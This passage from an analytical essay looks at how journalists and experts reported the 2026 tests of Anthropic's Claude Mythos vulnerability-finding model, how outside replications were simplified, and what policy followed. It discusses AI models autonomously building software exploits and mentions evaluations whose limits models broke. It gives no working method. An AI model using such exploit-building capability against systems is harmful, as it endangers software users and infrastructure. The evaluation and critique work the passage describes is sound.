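| It was much better at finding bugs than other models in April | Supported, weakly | Mosk's comparison and XBOW's test; no one has compared models on one large codebase with equal budgets |
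| No other model can match it now | Weakened | Anthropic's own Mythos 5 does better; Semgrep's August ranking adds little |
| There are thousands more severe vulnerabilities | Supported on whether the bugs are real, weakened on severity | Outside firms confirmed most of the bugs they reviewed, but maintainers rated many as less severe |
| Restricting access was the right decision | Untested | Mosk finds that firms with access benefited, but nobody can observe what a general release would have done |

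## How have these checks changed what the public believed?

Most people learned about these tests from headlines, newsletters and blog posts, whose writers had to reduce many separate claims to one verdict, usually that Mythos was terrifying or overhyped. These accounts show what journalists and experts told readers at each stage, but they are only indirect evidence of what the public believed, which would take surveys to measure.

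### The first week

Anthropic worded its announcement of 7 April more carefully than some journalists reported it. Anthropic reported thousands of severe flaws and said that "some" were in each major operating system and browser, which would be true even if each had only one or two. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's latest AI model identifies 'thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities'* combined the two claims, so that the thousands seemed to be in every major operating system and browser.

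Thomas Friedman, a New York Times columnist, warned that wide release of Claude Mythos would let every criminal and terrorist organisation hack any major infrastructure system. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport quotes this warning in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*. Anthropic's own documents didn't support it. They reported that an early version of the model had failed on a simulated industrial control system.

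The day after the announcement, Marcus objected in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that Anthropic had tested the model with sandboxing turned off, that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that the model was only incrementally better than its predecessors. He felt that "we were played". The sandbox objection is right about the Firefox test, but Fort notes that Anthropic also described an attack that combined four browser flaws to escape the sandbox. Outsiders couldn't check that attack, but readers who saw only Marcus's list wouldn't know that Anthropic had claimed it.

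Other critics focused on cost. According to Ta Nea, Marcus Hutchins, who helped stop the WannaCry attack in 2017, complained that Anthropic had spent almost $20,000 on an OpenBSD bug that nobody could exploit. Ciaran Martin, who once led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that this was a lot of money for one bug. But the same money also paid for several dozen other findings, and a stranger could use the bug to crash a machine, though not to take it over. Hutchins made a better argument about the bug's age. OpenBSD has about 0.1% of the market and pays no bounties for bugs, so few researchers had a reason to look. Finding a 27-year-old bug there is therefore less impressive than finding one in software that researchers had examined closely.

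### Did Tom's Hardware retract its story?

Days after its first story, Tom's Hardware published a much more sceptical one, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*. It pointed out that Anthropic had extrapolated its claim of thousands of severe bugs from 198 reviewed reports, a fair criticism that many early stories had missed.

The article also introduced errors. It said Mythos could not exploit any of the flaws it found in the Linux kernel, but the model had failed only at remote attacks and had built exploits that worked for users who already had an account. It also described about 7,000 entry points in a thousand open-source projects as 7,000 separate pieces of software. Its conclusion, "part-marketing, part-truth", was milder than its headline.

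Tom's Hardware published a second opinion without retracting its first, although Ta Nea reported that it had withdrawn its original coverage. A copy of the first story from 2 May still has the original headline, and the second is a separate article that isn't marked as a correction.

### How AISLE's caveats disappeared

In his post about cheap models, Fort cautioned that they had been given an isolated function and hints, and had no tools. He also wrote that "Mythos-class capability genuinely separates" from the rest in inventing a way around the size limit in the FreeBSD exploit.

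These caveats came near the end. The summary at the top told readers that AISLE had taken the vulnerabilities in Anthropic's showcase and that small models "recovered much of the same analysis", which made a test of two bugs sound broader than it was. Many people repeated the summary without the caveats:

- Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to AISLE's post with "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion", according to TelecomLive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*.
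- On 13 April, Schneier (2026), in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, wrote that AISLE had replicated the vulnerabilities Anthropic found with older, cheaper, public models. Six hours later, a reader pointed out in the comments that the models had been told where to look and often reported bugs in repaired code.
- Resilient Cyber's *The AI Cyber Capability Curve* claimed that AISLE's research "demolishes" the argument that only the largest models pose this problem. That argument rested on the UK institute's simulated attacks, and a test of whether models recognise a flaw in one function can't refute a result about carrying out a long attack.

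Newport made a different mistake by counting the same experiment more than once. He listed a report from the head of Hugging Face, Fort's experiment at AISLE and a remark by Schneier as several similar findings. The Hugging Face report was about AISLE's experiment, as a reader pointed out under the article, and Schneier's post that week had also relied on it. AISLE's launch announcement (2025) lists Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face's chief scientist, as an investor, so the Hugging Face report wasn't wholly disinterested either.

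The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* has one of the most dramatic headlines but one of the more careful texts. The headline credits "small open models", but Vidoc used GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which are neither. The article says that AISLE and Vidoc had weakened the claim of exclusivity "without disputing the model's overall performance". Readers who went beyond the headline also learned about the repaired code and Mythos's possible lead in building exploits.

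A few days after his first post, Schneier published a more careful essay with David Lie in The Globe and Mail and on Schneier on Security. They warned that models that catch nearly every real bug also report nonexistent bugs in repaired code.

The table shows which of the main caveats each account passed on.

| Account | Models saw only the relevant code | Prompts contained hints | Models flagged repaired code | Building exploits is a separate matter |
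|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Partly ("a simplified preparation") | No | No | No |
| Schneier, 13 April | No | No | No | Yes |
| Newport | No | No | No | No |
| Schneier and Lie, 17 April | No | No | Yes | No |
| The Decoder | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the five mentioned the hints, although the one in the OpenBSD prompt did more than any other detail to weaken the comparison.

The LessWrong essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports a tie between Schneier and AISLE, based on LinkedIn. AISLE's October 2025 launch announcement doesn't name him, but he could have joined later. He doesn't disclose a tie in his April and May posts about AISLE's results. The connection remains unproven unless Schneier or AISLE confirms it.

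### Corrections, and errors in the other direction

Fort corrected himself faster than most of the people who cited him did. He added the test on repaired code by 9 April. In his second post, he described the first result more narrowly, saying that small models can recognise a flaw "when handed the right snippet of code with leading context". The debate might have gone differently if he had said this at the start of his first post.

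Semgrep published its counter-test on 17 April. The opening claim was harsher than its tables supported, and people who defended Mythos simplified the test further. The LessWrong essay says Semgrep ran the models through Claude Code with various tools, but Semgrep's post doesn't mention any tools.

### A maintainer and a rival model

On 11 May, curl's maintainer published *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026). The title was accurate, and the post had an easily quoted conclusion, that the hype had been "primarily marketing". In the next paragraph, Stenberg cautioned that curl was only one codebase.

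Stenberg was sceptical about Mythos's lead over other tools, but he wrote that AI analysers in general find flaws far better than traditional ones, and that projects which don't use them give attackers time to find what they missed. His post is therefore not evidence that the whole danger was imaginary. On 2 July he added the full Mythos report to the post, so outsiders could see how the scan had been done.

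Two days after Stenberg's verdict, Schneier published a short post on the UK institute's evaluation of a rival model. The title of Schneier (2026), *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, overstates what the institute's attack simulations could show. GPT-5.5 had matched the April version of Mythos Preview on one simulation, but the simulations don't test whether a model can find unknown bugs. Schneier added that a smaller, cheaper model was "just as good" with more scaffolding, again without the cautions in his essay with Lie.

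Schneier on Security's notice for one of his interviews, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, also summarizes him differently from how it quotes him. It credits him with the view that many smaller models are just as capable, but in the quotation he says only that Mythos "might not be" a step change on the evidence so far.

Some coverage in May separated finding bugs from exploiting them. Income Magazine, a Romanian outlet, relayed a CNBC report in which Ben Harris, who runs the security company watchTowr, said researchers got very similar results by combining existing models. Klaudia Kloc, the head of Vidoc, said those models were powerful enough to find zero-days on a large scale. Researchers in the same report said Mythos differed mainly in building exploits automatically. Kloc's company sells a product that uses public models, so her view is unsurprising, but the distinction between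 finding and exploiting bugs matches the evidence better than most April headlines did.

By November, the argument with curl's maintainers had moved on from whether Mythos was special to whether the bugs Anthropic reported counted as vulnerabilities.

### Anthropic's response

Carlini answered one challenge directly by confirming to flyingpenguin that Mythos Preview was the model behind the FreeBSD discovery. Anthropic's clearest response to the larger questions was to publish more data. Schneier and Lie had complained in April that nobody could judge the model without knowing how often it raised false alarms. On 22 May, Anthropic published the outside firms' verdicts on 1,752 findings, along with a larger total. It argued that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch bugs, and no longer on how fast they could find them.

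The new figures addressed only part of the complaint, because they gave a rate of false reports for a reviewed sample but not for everything the model produced. It is unclear how much credit the critics deserve for the update, since Ta Nea had reported in April that Anthropic already planned to publish its partners' findings and fixes by 6 July.

In April, Anthropic presented its restriction of the model as a temporary head start for defenders, so the case for restricting it never depended on rivals staying behind for long. Critics who argued that rivals would soon catch up were agreeing with Anthropic's forecast. They contradicted Anthropic only if they meant that other models could already do the same things in April.

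### Marketing, a real gain, or both?

The harshest accusations of marketing concern the restriction on access to the model. flyingpenguin called Project Glasswing "regulatory capture", meaning that a company bends its industry's rules to its own advantage. According to Ta Nea, flyingpenguin also linked the timing to a possible stock market listing. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. In *Cybersecurity after Mythos*, mtslive compares the restricted model to an Hermès handbag that people want partly because they can't buy it.

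These motives are plausible, and Anthropic could have been short of computing capacity, eager for publicity and sincerely worried about attackers all at once. Its motives don't affect whether the model can build an exploit. Re-running the showcase bugs can't reveal those motives, so the replications couldn't settle this part of the argument.

One of flyingpenguin's arguments is weaker than it looks. The post notes that the 244-page system card uses the word "thousands" only once, and not about vulnerabilities. But Anthropic made its claim about thousands of vulnerabilities in an announcement the same day, so the claim's absence from the card doesn't show that Anthropic lacked evidence. The post's stronger criticism is that the card has no count of zero-days and no table of false positives.

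The best counterargument is that sceptics concentrated on finding bugs and missed how much better the models had become at exploiting them. The LessWrong essay makes this case at length, and some of the sceptics' favourite sources support it. Fort acknowledged that building exploits might depend more on the most advanced models than finding bugs does. Schneier wrote that the new models produce effective exploits "without human involvement", in the same post where he called the launch a PR play. Newport suggested that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a handful of benchmarks. That became hard to defend after ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview built complete exploits for far more of the benchmark's bugs than any other model.

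Mainly sceptical commentators under-reported the gain, often answering a claim about exploits with "small models found the same bugs". Tom's Hardware's first story and Friedman's column are very unlikely to have led readers to underestimate Mythos.

### Did any decisions change?

The checks most clearly influenced later checks. For example, Brower's question led Fort to test repaired code, and clearbluejar gave Fort's scanner a harder test. The checks' effects on companies and governments are much harder to trace.

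Some companies turned to ordinary models when they couldn't get Mythos. Phil Venables, formerly Google's chief information security officer, described them in Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (30 June 2026). He said they panicked, then ran GPT, Claude Opus or Gemini on their own code and found plenty of vulnerabilities. This fits what AISLE and Vidoc had been saying, but in his account the companies acted because Anthropic's announcement had frightened them. He doesn't mention the replications or say how many companies did this.

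Anthropic also widened access by adding 150 partners to Project Glasswing, several times the original number, according to mtslive. Schneier and Lie had argued that about fifty companies could not replace the expertise of the whole research community, and had asked for access for academics and for specialists in fields such as medical devices. However, Anthropic had described the limited release as a first step from the beginning, so it may have widened access regardless of this criticism.

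Fort writes that a US government directive suspended access to Mythos for people who were not US nationals, and that customers then lost it. AISLE markets itself as a European alternative, so this claim needs to be checked against the directive itself. If it is correct, the cheap-model results didn't persuade officials that restrictions were pointless.

Opponents of restriction didn't need those results to make their case. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe argues that stricter release rules also hold back startups and independent researchers who work on defence. That argument is stronger if Mythos is much better than other models, because defenders then lose more by going without it.

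Schneier and Lie made the most specific policy demands, calling for internationally coordinated independent audits, compulsory disclosure of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to accept embedded evaluators, which comes closest to the first demand, though the pledges are voluntary. Over the summer, models had broken the limits of outside tests, which is a likelier cause of the pledges than an argument made in April about small models.

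The checks can't have led to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, nine months before the Mythos announcement. The code already called for developers of the most capable models to bring in independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Timing alone doesn't show whether the checks influenced SB 315, an Illinois measure on outside audits. Any link is a guess without testimony or drafting notes that cite the Mythos tests.

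Audit rules also might not have answered the questions in this dispute. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own safety procedures could approve the April launch without reading the search logs or running Opus 4.6 for comparison.
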